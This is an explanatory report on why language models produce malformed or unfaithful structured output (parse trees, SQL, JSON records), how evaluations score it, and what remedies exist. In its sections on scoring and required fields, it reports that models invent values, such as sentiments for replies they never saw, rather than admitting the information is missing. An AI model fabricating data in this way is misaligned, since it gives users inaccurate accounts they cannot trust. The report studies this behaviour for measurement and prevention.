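# Invalid and unfaithful output from language models in structured sequence-to-sequence tasks, and how to prevent it

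## What counts as an invalid or an unfaithful output?

In a structured sequence-to-sequence task, a language model reads one sequence and writes another that must follow a formal structure, such as a grammatical tree for a sentence, a database query for a question, or a record with fixed fields for an invoice. The output is invalid if it breaks the rules of that structure, and the next program then rejects it. The output is unfaithful if it contains a name, word or number that the input does not support, even if it follows every rule. A rejected output is easy to notice, but a record with the wrong price may load without error and stay in a database for months.

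### Tokens, probabilities and brackets

Models build their output from tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Token boundaries need not match the structure of the output. For example, a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) may treat three opening brackets in a row as one, two or three tokens, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out.

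At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The result is the next-token distribution. Software takes a token from it, either the most probable one or a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for the tokens of the output y. The probability of the whole output is then a product with one factor per step:

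P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

No factor in this product refers to trees, queries or records. Softmax also never returns exactly zero, so every string of tokens has a nonzero probability, including strings that are missing a bracket.

A tree is not a string, so somebody has to decide how to write it as one. That step is linearisation. Constituency parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into nested and labelled phrases, shows it well. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Constituency Parsing using LLMs*, take the sentence "Singapore is located in Asia" as their example. With only the phrases marked, its tree in bracket form is:

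```
(S (NP Singapore) (VP is (VP located (PP in (NP Asia)))))
```

Each opening bracket starts a unit, and the label after it gives the unit's type. S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and PP a prepositional phrase. Five brackets close after "Asia" because five units end there, from the noun phrase up to the sentence. In the full tree, each word also has its own brackets and a part-of-speech label, such as NNP for a proper noun.

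Besides brackets, Bai and colleagues write the same tree as a list of parser actions and as a series of short English statements (for example, that "in Asia" is a prepositional phrase). With any encoding, a program must be able to rebuild the tree from the string, and where it cannot, even a perfect model loses points. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, 2026) tests an encoding for trees whose phrases have gaps in them. The encoding identifies a word by its spelling and always selects the first match, so it makes errors when a sentence contains the same word twice. A model that reproduced this encoding perfectly would score at most 98.95 F1 on the paper's English development set. F1, the usual accuracy score for parsers, runs to 100 and combines the share of predicted phrases that are right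 with the share of true phrases that the parser found.

### Four damaged trees

Each line below damages the Singapore tree in one place.

```
missing bracket  (S (NP Singapore) (VP is (VP located (PP in (NP Asia))))
empty leaf       (S (NP Singapore) (VP is (VP located (PP in (NP)))))
changed word     (S (NP Singapore) (VP is (VP situated (PP in (NP Asia)))))
wrong label      (S (NP Singapore) (VP is (VP located (NP in (NP Asia)))))
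```

The tree with the missing bracket is ill-formed, or invalid, because it breaks the rules of the required format, so a parser or schema check rejects it. The tree with the empty leaf is also ill-formed, because it breaks the rule that every label must have a word under it. Its brackets balance, so a simple bracket counter would accept it. Bai and colleagues also found the opposite fault, a single part-of-speech label covering the three words "had been putting".

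Validity depends on how fully the rules are written down. JSON is a text format made of named fields and values. The rules for a JSON output are in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, their types and the permitted values. A database also has a schema, which lists its tables and columns. The validity rate is the share of outputs that pass the format check.

If a parser writes "situated" where the sentence has "located", the tree is correctly formatted but belongs to a different sentence. An output is unfaithful if it contains something the input does not support, or if it omits or changes something in the input. Bai and colleagues report cases in which a parsing model changes "84" to "81", repeats a phrase it has already parsed, or keeps writing after the sentence has ended. A program can catch all of these errors by aligning the tree's leaves with the input sentence, which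 it does not need for counting brackets.

That is a practical boundary because published definitions differ. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* counts a parse tree as valid only if it has balanced brackets, proper labels, and every word of the sentence. Its method enforces this with an input-dependent grammar, a set of rules built for each input. Such a grammar can require the input's words at the leaves, which makes "situated" a format error.

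In the tree with the wrong label, "in Asia" is marked as a noun phrase (NP). The tree is valid, because its brackets balance and NP is a legitimate label, and it is faithful, because its leaves are the words of the sentence in order. The output is merely wrong, and only a check against the correct analysis can find the error. In parsing, unfaithful output is easy to distinguish from merely wrong output because the words are separate from the analysis. The distinction is less clear when the task is to fill in a record, because a wrong value there is usually also one that the document does not support.

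Database queries bring in one more kind of error. Suppose a table called countries has the columns name and continent, and a user asks which continent Singapore is in. A model might write:

```
SELECT region FROM countries WHERE name = 'Singapore';
```

The line obeys the grammar of SQL, the standard query language, but the table has no column called region. This is an invented name, a well-formed reference to something that is not in the permitted set, and the database will return an error. By contrast, a query for a column that exists but holds something else will run and return an answer. Permitted sets can be very large. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* includes experiments on extracting facts from text with names drawn from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, where the set holds 2.7 million entities and 888 relations. *Tracing Hallucinations in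 LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) describes a similar fault in generated code and software models, where correct syntax can contain invented class hierarchies.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Unfaithful output is commonly called hallucination. The term's technical sense owes much to research on summarization, where *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction in terms of contradiction. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. For example, if an article says the first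 Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. It is extrinsic if a summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has started clinical trials when the article never mentions China.

Structured output can contradict the input, for example by changing "84" to "81", or add to it, for example with a tree that continues past the end of the sentence. In a JSON example of addition from *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), the source text supports the occupation "country music artist", but the record has "American country music artist" and still passes any schema check.

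Structured tasks are less tolerant of additions and paraphrases than summarization is. Maynez and colleagues accept an addition to a summary if it is true and improves the summary, and they do not count a paraphrase as a hallucination. A parse tree allows neither, because its leaves must be the words of the sentence. If the sentence says "located", then "situated" is an error even though it means the same thing. Records fall somewhere in between, depending largely on the scorer. For example, Singh and colleagues give no credit on their main measure for "United States" where the reference answer is "American".

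Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Given the sentence "Singapore is located in Europe", a faithful parser puts "Europe" in the tree. Putting "Asia" there would be unfaithful, even though it is factually correct.

Some recent papers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as inconsistent with the input. By these definitions, every unfaithful output discussed above is intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) links such changes in definition to the move from specific tasks to open-ended generation, where there may be no source document to contradict. *HalluScan* (2026) also counts output in the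 wrong format as hallucination. Combining the two is unhelpful for structured tasks, because a program can check whether an output is well-formed without using the input, but it cannot check faithfulness that way. In the rest of this report, hallucination means only unfaithful output.

### Why a chart parser cannot lose a bracket

An older family of parsers never produces an ill-formed tree. A chart parser searches among trees and nothing else. There are 14 ways to divide a five-word sentence into nested pairs and about 1.8 billion for a sentence of twenty words, so the parser does not try them one by one. It solves short stretches of words, called spans, and combines the results into longer ones. In the version by Stern, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *A Minimal Span-Based Neural Constituency Parser*, a neural network scores each span for being a unit of the tree and scores each label the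 span might carry. If i and j are the positions where a span begins and ends, its best total is

best(i, j) = max over labels ℓ of label(i, j, ℓ) + max over split points k of [span(i, k) + span(k, j) + best(i, k) + best(k, j)]

For "located in Asia", the algorithm compares a split after "located" with a split after "in", using the totals it has already stored for "in Asia" and "located in". It continues with longer phrases until it reaches the full sentence, then retrieves the best splits from the top down. The running time grows with the cube of the sentence length.

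A neural chart parser's network does not generate words or brackets. Each word in the input becomes a leaf of the tree, and a program adds the brackets when it prints the finished tree. The parser therefore cannot produce an empty leaf or a word that isn't in the input, such as "situated". The chart parser that Bai and colleagues used as a baseline gave no invalid trees on any of six test sets. Chart parsers can still assign wrong labels, and *Fast Rule-Based Decoding* (2022) notes that the top-scoring tree from a neural chart parser sometimes violates the rules of syntax.

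*What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?* (2018) reports an experiment in which a parser of this kind decided on each span independently, without a search to ensure that the chosen spans formed a tree. On the development set, 94.5% of the outputs were still valid trees, and accuracy hardly changed. The network had learned most of what makes a tree valid, and the search was needed only for the remaining 5.5% of outputs.

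### Parsing as translation

In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014) dropped the search. They took a network of the kind then new in machine translation, with nothing in it specific to parsing, and trained it to "translate" English sentences into bracketed trees. After training on about 11 million sentences that existing parsers had annotated, it reached an F1 of 92.5 on the standard test of newspaper text, a record at the time, and it parsed over a hundred sentences a second. The approach was appealing because one design could serve translation, parsing and anything else that people could write as a string.

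When trained on just the standard set of 40,000 newspaper sentences, the network produced malformed trees for only 25 of 1,700 development sentences, or 1.5%. With the larger training set, it produced 14, all for sentences or fragments without proper final punctuation, which were rare in the training data. Vinyals and colleagues repaired malformed trees by adding brackets at the beginning or end until they balanced, which made the trees valid but not necessarily correct.

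Their network could not have written "situated", however. It had 90,000 words in its input vocabulary but only 128 symbols in its output vocabulary, so it produced the tree's structure without the words. It sometimes skipped a word but could not swap one for another. Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid explain that a large output vocabulary hurt those early networks. Modern pre-trained models already generate text in the same vocabulary that they read, so writing the words out suits them. The 2026 parser copies the whole sentence and inserts tree-building actions between the words. Its designers report that it beats all earlier sequence-to-sequence parsers on the main English benchmark. It also enforces no preconditions on what comes next. A model that writes out the words can write the wrong ones, so its output can contain altered words as well as missing brackets.

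### Scores that leave out the failures

Evalb, the standard scoring script for parsers, leaves out invalid trees, which inflates the score of any model that produces many. Suppose one parser returns valid trees for 60 sentences out of 100 and averages 90 on those, while another returns 100 valid trees and averages 85. The first parser scores higher on valid outputs alone, but its average drops to 54 if each failure counts as zero. The excluded sentences are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Bai and colleagues found unmatched brackets especially often in long sentences, which their parsers also handled worse in general, so the higher score on valid trees partly reflects easier sentences.

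Leaving out invalid trees can raise scores substantially. When Bai and colleagues reran another group's three-stage prompting method for GPT-4, it scored 79.96 on valid trees and 75.86 on all trees. Leaving out invalid trees can also reverse a comparison. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model they tested without worked examples, scored higher on legal text (73.42) than on news (72.56) when only valid trees counted, but lower on legal text (53.59) than on news (57.99) when invalid trees counted as zero.

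Singh and colleagues apply the stricter rule to JSON, where a response that fails to parse or violates its schema gets zero for its values. This rule also has a drawback, since a tree missing one bracket scores no better than an empty reply, even if nearly every phrase is right. It is sensible to report both figures with the validity rate.

### Three remedies

Engineers have three main ways to reduce these errors. At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would make the output invalid to zero, then chooses from the remaining tokens. Fine-tuning trains the model's weights further, either on examples of the task or with rewards for good outputs. Prompting changes only the model's input text, using instructions, a schema or worked examples. Engineers often combine prompting with validate and retry, in which a program checks the finished output and, if it fails,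 sends the model the error message and asks it to try again.

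## Why does a model trained to predict the next token make these errors?

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to give a higher probability to each next token in a large body of text. This objective has no separate term for balancing brackets or matching numbers to their source. Researchers have proposed several explanations for errors in structured output, and experiments support two of them well. The first is that unreliable components inside a model can outweigh the ones that count brackets correctly. The second is that a model learns to guess when its training gives no credit for "I don't know". The other explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

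### Small risks over long outputs

Suppose each token has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong, whatever came before it. An output of n tokens is then free of errors with probability 0.9999ⁿ:

```
   900 tokens    0.9999^900   = 0.914
24,400 tokens    0.9999^24400 = 0.087
```

A model this reliable would get a short record right about 91% of the time and a very long one about 9% of the time. However, this calculation wrongly assumes that token errors are independent. Most tokens in a JSON record are nearly certain, such as the colon after a field name, and almost all errors occur at a few harder ones, such as the last group of brackets or an unfamiliar surname.

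The error rate per token also varies with the input. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model LLaMA-7B on news sentences, and it produced invalid trees for 0.5% of news sentences and 16.2% of legal ones. If the trees were equally long, the error rate per token would be about 35 times higher on legal text. When errors are concentrated in some inputs, more outputs are free of errors at the same average risk. For example, if one document in ten has a risk of 0.001 per token and the other nine have none, the average risk is still 0.0001, but about 90% of the 24,400-token outputs contain no errors, compared with 9% when every document has the average risk.

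The sum explains why errors are more likely in longer outputs, but it can't be used to predict a failure rate. Parsers do worse on long sentences, which is consistent with compounding, but long sentences are also harder to analyse.

### Counting open brackets

Theorists study nesting with Dyck languages, which are sets of balanced bracket strings. With two types of bracket, "([])" belongs to the language and "([)]" does not. A program can check such strings with a stack, a list where each opening bracket adds an item and each closing bracket removes the most recent one.

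Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have no built-in stack. They rely on attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proved that in a transformer of fixed size, the effect of changing one input symbol shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the input. A single bracket can determine whether a string balances, so the model's predictions cannot stay close to certain on long enough strings.

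Hahn's theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. Yao and colleagues proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) that transformers can handle Dyck languages if nesting has a fixed maximum depth. Parse trees and JSON records rarely nest very deeply, so Hahn's theorem doesn't explain a bracket missing from the tree of a twenty-word sentence. The later proof shows that a solution exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

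*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether real models find it. Seven models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters had to finish short lines of Python such as `print(str(str(str(123`, which needs four closing brackets. Every model scored 100% when the line needed one or two. Most did badly at three and four, and all four sizes of GPT-2 scored 0% at four.

The researchers then measured which token each component of a model favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head out of 1,024 chose correctly almost every time and beat the full model, which averaged 96%. It attended mainly to the name of the outermost function, whose bracket was still open. Many other components raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together, and errors occurred when this noise outweighed the reliable signal. To test this, the researchers multiplied the output of the most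 reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% at both three and four brackets, so the model already had the ability when it was failing every time. Rai and colleagues caution that their synthetic examples may exaggerate the gain. The models are also small and old by today's standards.

Other recent work traces how models keep track of open quotation marks and brackets. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a two-step mechanism for closing a string in code. First, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. Then an attention head in a later layer carries the type to the end of the string. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) finds a mechanism closer to a real stack. In the model it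 examines, 26 of 144 components encode each bracket, update a record of which types are open, read off the type due next and turn it into a closing bracket. Erasing the stack record cut accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing the same amount of random information left it at around 60%.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines how a model completes "< u , v" with ">", which it gives a probability of 0.547. A comma and a third item would also be valid, so the remaining probability is not an error rate. Attention in three layers carries information about the opening bracket forward. Probability can also shift from ">" to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, which suggests that the model represents whether a bracket is open separately from its type. Such a model could close a bracket at the right point but with the wrong symbol.

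### Tokens that do not match the symbols

Tokenisation makes the counting harder. All seven models that Rai and colleagues studied have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose the number in one prediction. It could in principle write two brackets and then two more, but they found that a model that departs from its tokeniser's grouping hardly ever produces the right total.

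Grouping brackets into tokens also makes it harder for the network's feed-forward neurons, which do much of the processing between attention steps, to promote only the right token. Each neuron has a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary and can promote the tokens at either the top or the bottom. In one CodeLlama neuron's ranking, the single bracket is near the bottom and the groups of three and four are near the top. This neuron can promote the single bracket or the group of four, but whenever it promotes the group of four, it also promotes the group of three.

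This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody in the study retrained a model with one token per bracket to see whether the errors disappeared. An example from outside structured output also suggests that tokenisation can cause errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which the model reads in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the answer right. A model can work around tokenisation if it has room to write out intermediate steps, but a parser that must output only the tree does not have that room.

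### Copying against expectation

When a parser copies a word from its input sentence, both the input word and the patterns the model learned in training influence its output. The proposed explanation is that the learned patterns sometimes outweigh the input, so the model replaces a rare word with a more likely one.

Bai and colleagues counted the failures. The table gives averages over their six test sets, in percent of trees.

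| Model | Wrong number of words | Altered word | No usable parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 27.3 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, five examples | 25.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 5.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Trees with the wrong number of words far outnumber trees with an altered word. The number is often wrong because the model repeats or continues the text. Altered words are mostly numbers, nouns and adjectives, which carry much of a sentence's specific content.

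The counts show that copying fails, but not why. The change from "84" to "81" does not illustrate the usual explanation well, because 81 is not obviously the likelier number. A proper test would put common and rare words in the same position of the same sentence and compare how often each is copied correctly.

Interpretability research makes the explanation more credible. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that found "induction heads" and found that separate attention heads handle information in the prompt and information stored in the weights. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the context and copies what followed it. If a sentence contains the same word twice, the head could copy what followed the wrong occurrence, and the output would then skip or repeat a stretch of text. That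 would fit the errors in the table, but it remains a conjecture for parsing.

### Unfamiliar formats

Bracketed parse trees are rare on the web, so a model may have been trained on too few of them. Bai and colleagues give this explanation for the low scores they found without training on the task. They compared three encodings of the tree, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five worked examples. Brackets, which resemble program code, scored 26.4 F1. Short English statements scored about three points lower, and lists of parser actions, which don't resemble ordinary text, scored badly.

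The English statements did not score highest, as they should have if only familiarity mattered. But they are also much longer, because they repeat words for every phrase, and the parser actions require the model to keep track of a stack, so the comparison mixes familiarity with length and difficulty. LLaMA-7B's scores are clearer evidence that practice with the format helps. It scored 0 with instructions alone, 8.8 with five examples and 95.3 after fine-tuning on about 40,000 trees. However, this fine-tuned model is also the one that produced 16.2% invalid trees on legal text, so training on one kind of text does not guarantee valid trees on another.

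### Learning only from perfect prefixes

During standard training, a model predicts each token from a prefix that a person or a reliable program wrote. In use, the prefix is the model's own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the model drops a bracket in the middle of a tree, it must continue from a kind of text that was rare in its training data, and it may make further errors.

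Experiments on older systems support this idea. Bengio and colleagues, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), sometimes fed a network its own predictions during training, which improved its accuracy on constituency parsing and other tasks. Wang and Sennrich, in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), trained translation models on their own outputs and found fewer hallucinated translations of unfamiliar kinds of text.

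On the other hand, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al., 2021) argued that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after a human-written opening than after its own. The paper found only a small difference, which did not grow as the text went on, and the models often recovered from a bad start. However, the experiments used open-ended prose, where a model can recover from an odd sentence. A model that has written the wrong number in a record usually cannot correct it.

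A more recent paper, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026), used a filter that rejected some legal TypeScript programs. This forced models away from the tokens they would otherwise have generated, a side effect of masking discussed in a later section. With the filter, up to 6.7% of programs reached the token limit, compared with at most 0.1% without it. Fine-tuning on programs that the filter accepts reduced these failures by 74% to 94%. Models therefore seem to perform worse after unfamiliar prefixes. But the filter kept rejecting tokens after first forcing a model to change course, so it may have directly caused some of the later failures.

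Exposure bias is thus real in some settings, but how much it affects modern structured output is unknown. It may matter less than it used to, because training now commonly includes reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own outputs.

### When a guess scores better than a blank

The explanations so far deal mostly with malformed or badly copied output. Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation of why models state falsehoods when they could decline to answer.

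The part about pre-training links writing to judging. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid and some erroneous, and let |V| and |E| be the numbers of each. Any language model can serve as a judge of validity: it accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Test this judge on a half-and-half mixture of real training text and random errors, and call its error rate err_judge. If the training data contain no errors, the rate at which the model itself generates errors satisfies

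err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because an erroneous text that the judge wrongly accepts has a probability of at least 1/|E| when the model generates text, but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test. The term δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own text with probability above the threshold. Pre-training tends to make δ small. A calibrated model that gives some valid texts too little probability must therefore generate low-probability text about as often as those valid texts occur in real text, and most of that generated text will be wrong if errors greatly outnumber valid texts.

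A person's birthday, for example, could be any of 365 dates, and no pattern shows which one is correct. The theory implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The later *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such facts with grammar and spelling, which recur constantly and which models learn well. If this account is right, more training data should eliminate missing brackets long before it eliminates invented values.

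The theorem is about facts that a model must recall, though, whereas a model that fills in a record can usually find them in the document. The second part of the argument applies more directly to this task. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and a blank scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If an error loses L points, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which beats a blank only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For L = 3, that means being more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

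The *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also reports an experiment on the incentive. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When each error lost a point, however, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring favours the less careful system, but it does not show that such scoring made the models careless in the first place.

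Training experiments show that rewards can teach a model to guess or to stop guessing. *KARL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for factual questions, finds that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the reward also credited Qwen3-8B for admitting uncertainty. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual set, mostly ones it would have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The results depend heavily on how the rewards are set, however. *KARL* also reports that a fixed penalty for errors can drive a model early in training to abstain on almost everything, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) recommends only a moderate reward for abstaining.

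Critics of the scoring explanation mostly say it is incomplete. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one and pass that preference on through training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the explanation alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which on a strict reading would include "I don't know".

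Models also seem to guess when they have internal information that a question is unanswerable. Before a model wrote anything, Nguyen and colleagues compared its scores for the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an admission such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance in all ten models, yet on average it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components that promote an answer act mostly in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier given these components' outputs chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. The study does not trace the bias towards answering back to scoring or any other feature of training.

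### Required fields

Required fields make a model even more likely to guess, because they may leave it no valid way to abstain. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and asked how people had reacted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a JSON record with a required sentiment field.

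That 100% is partly a result of the test's design, because the schema forced the model to either invent a value or break the format. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format every time. A more informative condition allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value. GPT-5.5 then stopped inventing reactions, but nine smaller open-weight models still invented them in 60% to 100% of trials. Most of those nine also invented reactions when answering in prose, so the form cannot be the only cause.

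Whether the model invented a value also depended on the type of field. When GPT-5.5 filled in a record for a customer call that nobody had transcribed, it invented a sentiment in all 20 cases but never a quotation. The sentiment field accepted only values from a fixed list, while the quotation field accepted any text, so the model wrote there that no quote was available. Usman suggests that developers train models to treat a schema as binding and abstention as optional. That would explain the pattern, but the experiment compares finished models and cannot test how they learned this behavior.

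Some developers explicitly ask for filler. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting records from images, tells models to fill a missing required field with its default, or with the first allowed value if the field has a fixed list and no stated default. Unlike a string of placeholder characters, which is easy to spot later, the first item on a list looks exactly like a value that the model found. By contrast, *ExtractBench* (2026) lets a field be explicitly empty and counts any value put there as a hallucination.

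## How often do current models fail, and is a valid output a correct one?

In tests from 2026, the share of invalid outputs ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending largely on the size of the record the model had to write. Valid outputs were often wrong. When extracting short records from text, the strongest models of early 2026 nearly always followed the schema, but about one in six of their values did not exactly match the reference answer.

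### Large records from long documents

The most demanding of these tests is *ExtractBench*, by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues at Contextual AI. It has 35 PDFs in five groups, each sharing one schema. Three annotators spent 68 hours writing the correct records, which contain 12,867 values. The researchers gave each PDF, with its schema in the prompt, to six models current in early 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The SEC filings in the table are company reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

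| Documents | Fields in schema | Nesting depth | Tokens in correct record | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 3 | 883 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Sports results | 12 | 6 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Résumés | 31 | 4 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Research papers | 16 | 5 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| SEC filings | 369 | 4 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

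Of the 210 outputs, 107 (51%) were valid. No model produced a valid record for any SEC filing. If all fields in invalid outputs count as failures, 4.6% of fields passed overall. That average mostly reflects the filings, which contain 84% of the fields. Without them, 28% of fields passed.

Ferguson and colleagues also report 72.9% accuracy among valid outputs, but warn that this sample is biased because valid outputs tend to come from the easier documents. The figure also seems inconsistent with their own counts. By the schemas' field counts, the 107 valid outputs contained 1,874 fields, of which 844 (45%) passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a reported accuracy of 66.9% on valid outputs, but it passed no more than 59% of the fields in those outputs for any group of documents. The 72.9% probably comes from a more lenient score or a different set of fields, so it should not be compared with the pass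 rates in the table.

The 103 failures were of very different kinds.

| Failure | Outputs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 41 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Comma before a closing bracket | 31 | Both Claude and both Gemini models |
| PDF over the provider's page limit | 20 | Both Claude models |
| Record cut off before its end | 9 | Both Claude and both Gemini models |
| Input too long for the model | 2 | Both Claude models |

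The 22 outputs lost to page and input limits don't measure how well a model writes JSON. Anthropic's interface accepted PDFs of up to 100 pages, and the credit agreements average 137 pages, so the Claude models scored zero on this group, where every other model did best. Excluding the 22 rejections, 57% of outputs were valid. Empty responses are harder to classify because either the model or the provider's software may have caused them.

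The 0% on SEC filings is partly due to commas. Of the 42 outputs, 20 failed because they had a comma before a closing brace, which JavaScript allows but strict JSON does not. A more tolerant parser could have accepted the comma, but the records might still have failed the schema check or contained wrong values. Another 19 outputs were empty. The models failed to produce a 369-field record that a strict parser would accept, but the result doesn't measure how many of the values they found.

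### Why length mattered more than depth

Sports results have the deepest nesting of the five groups and also the highest validity, at 90%. Research papers have one less level of nesting but reached only 39%. The structure of a sports table is predictable because its levels repeat one pattern, with similar athlete records in each age group. A research paper's record can include more than 100 citations, and their fields vary. Each citation adds a chance of error and brings the output closer to its token limit. The research paper schema has 16 fields, but its lists hold 310 items per paper on average, so the number of fields is a poor guide to output length.

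Long inputs caused few failures when the provider accepted them. The four GPT and Gemini models gave valid output all 40 times on the credit agreements, the longest documents in the test, though the records for these documents take fewer than 900 tokens.

Still, the five schemas differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. The paper names schema breadth as the dominant predictor of failure in one place and output volume in another. It also gives two lengths for the SEC records, about 24,400 tokens in one table and about 2,900 in another. If the lower number is right, length can't explain why models did worse on the filings than on the research papers, and the 369 fields in the filings' schema are the more likely cause. A better test would use one schema and vary only the number of items. The research papers come close, with correct records of 815 to 91,261 tokens,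 but the paper reports the validity of the output only for the group as a whole.

Depth may harm the values more than the format. Only 12.5% of the sports fields passed, partly because the scoring compares whole lists. A list of athletes can therefore fail because of its structure even when most of the individual values are right.

### Schemas that providers refuse

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a structured-output mode, in which the developer sends the schema as a setting and the provider applies constrained decoding. Validity fell from 51% to 37% when Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 extractions in this mode, even though constrained decoding should prevent stray commas.

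Validity fell mostly because providers support only part of the JSON Schema language, and all three rejected the résumé schema. That schema had produced 26 valid outputs in the first experiment and now produced none. Those 26 were most of the 30 valid outputs lost. On the other four groups, validity was 48% with the schema in the prompt and 46% in structured mode.

Those totals are similar, but individual results shifted greatly in both directions. The Claude models now succeeded only on sports results, and GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%. On research papers, GPT-5 rose from 0% to 32% and GPT-5.2 from 6% to 51%. The paper's summary understates these gains. It gives a total of 14.7% for research papers, but the six models' figures average 24.5%, above the 20.8% of the first experiment.

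The paper suggests that tracking the grammar may compete with the model's capacity to attend to the document. That is doubtful, because separate software tracks the grammar, and the gains on research papers are evidence against it. The finding about refusals is firmer, and refusals are also easier to deal with, since a developer learns on the first request that a schema is refused.

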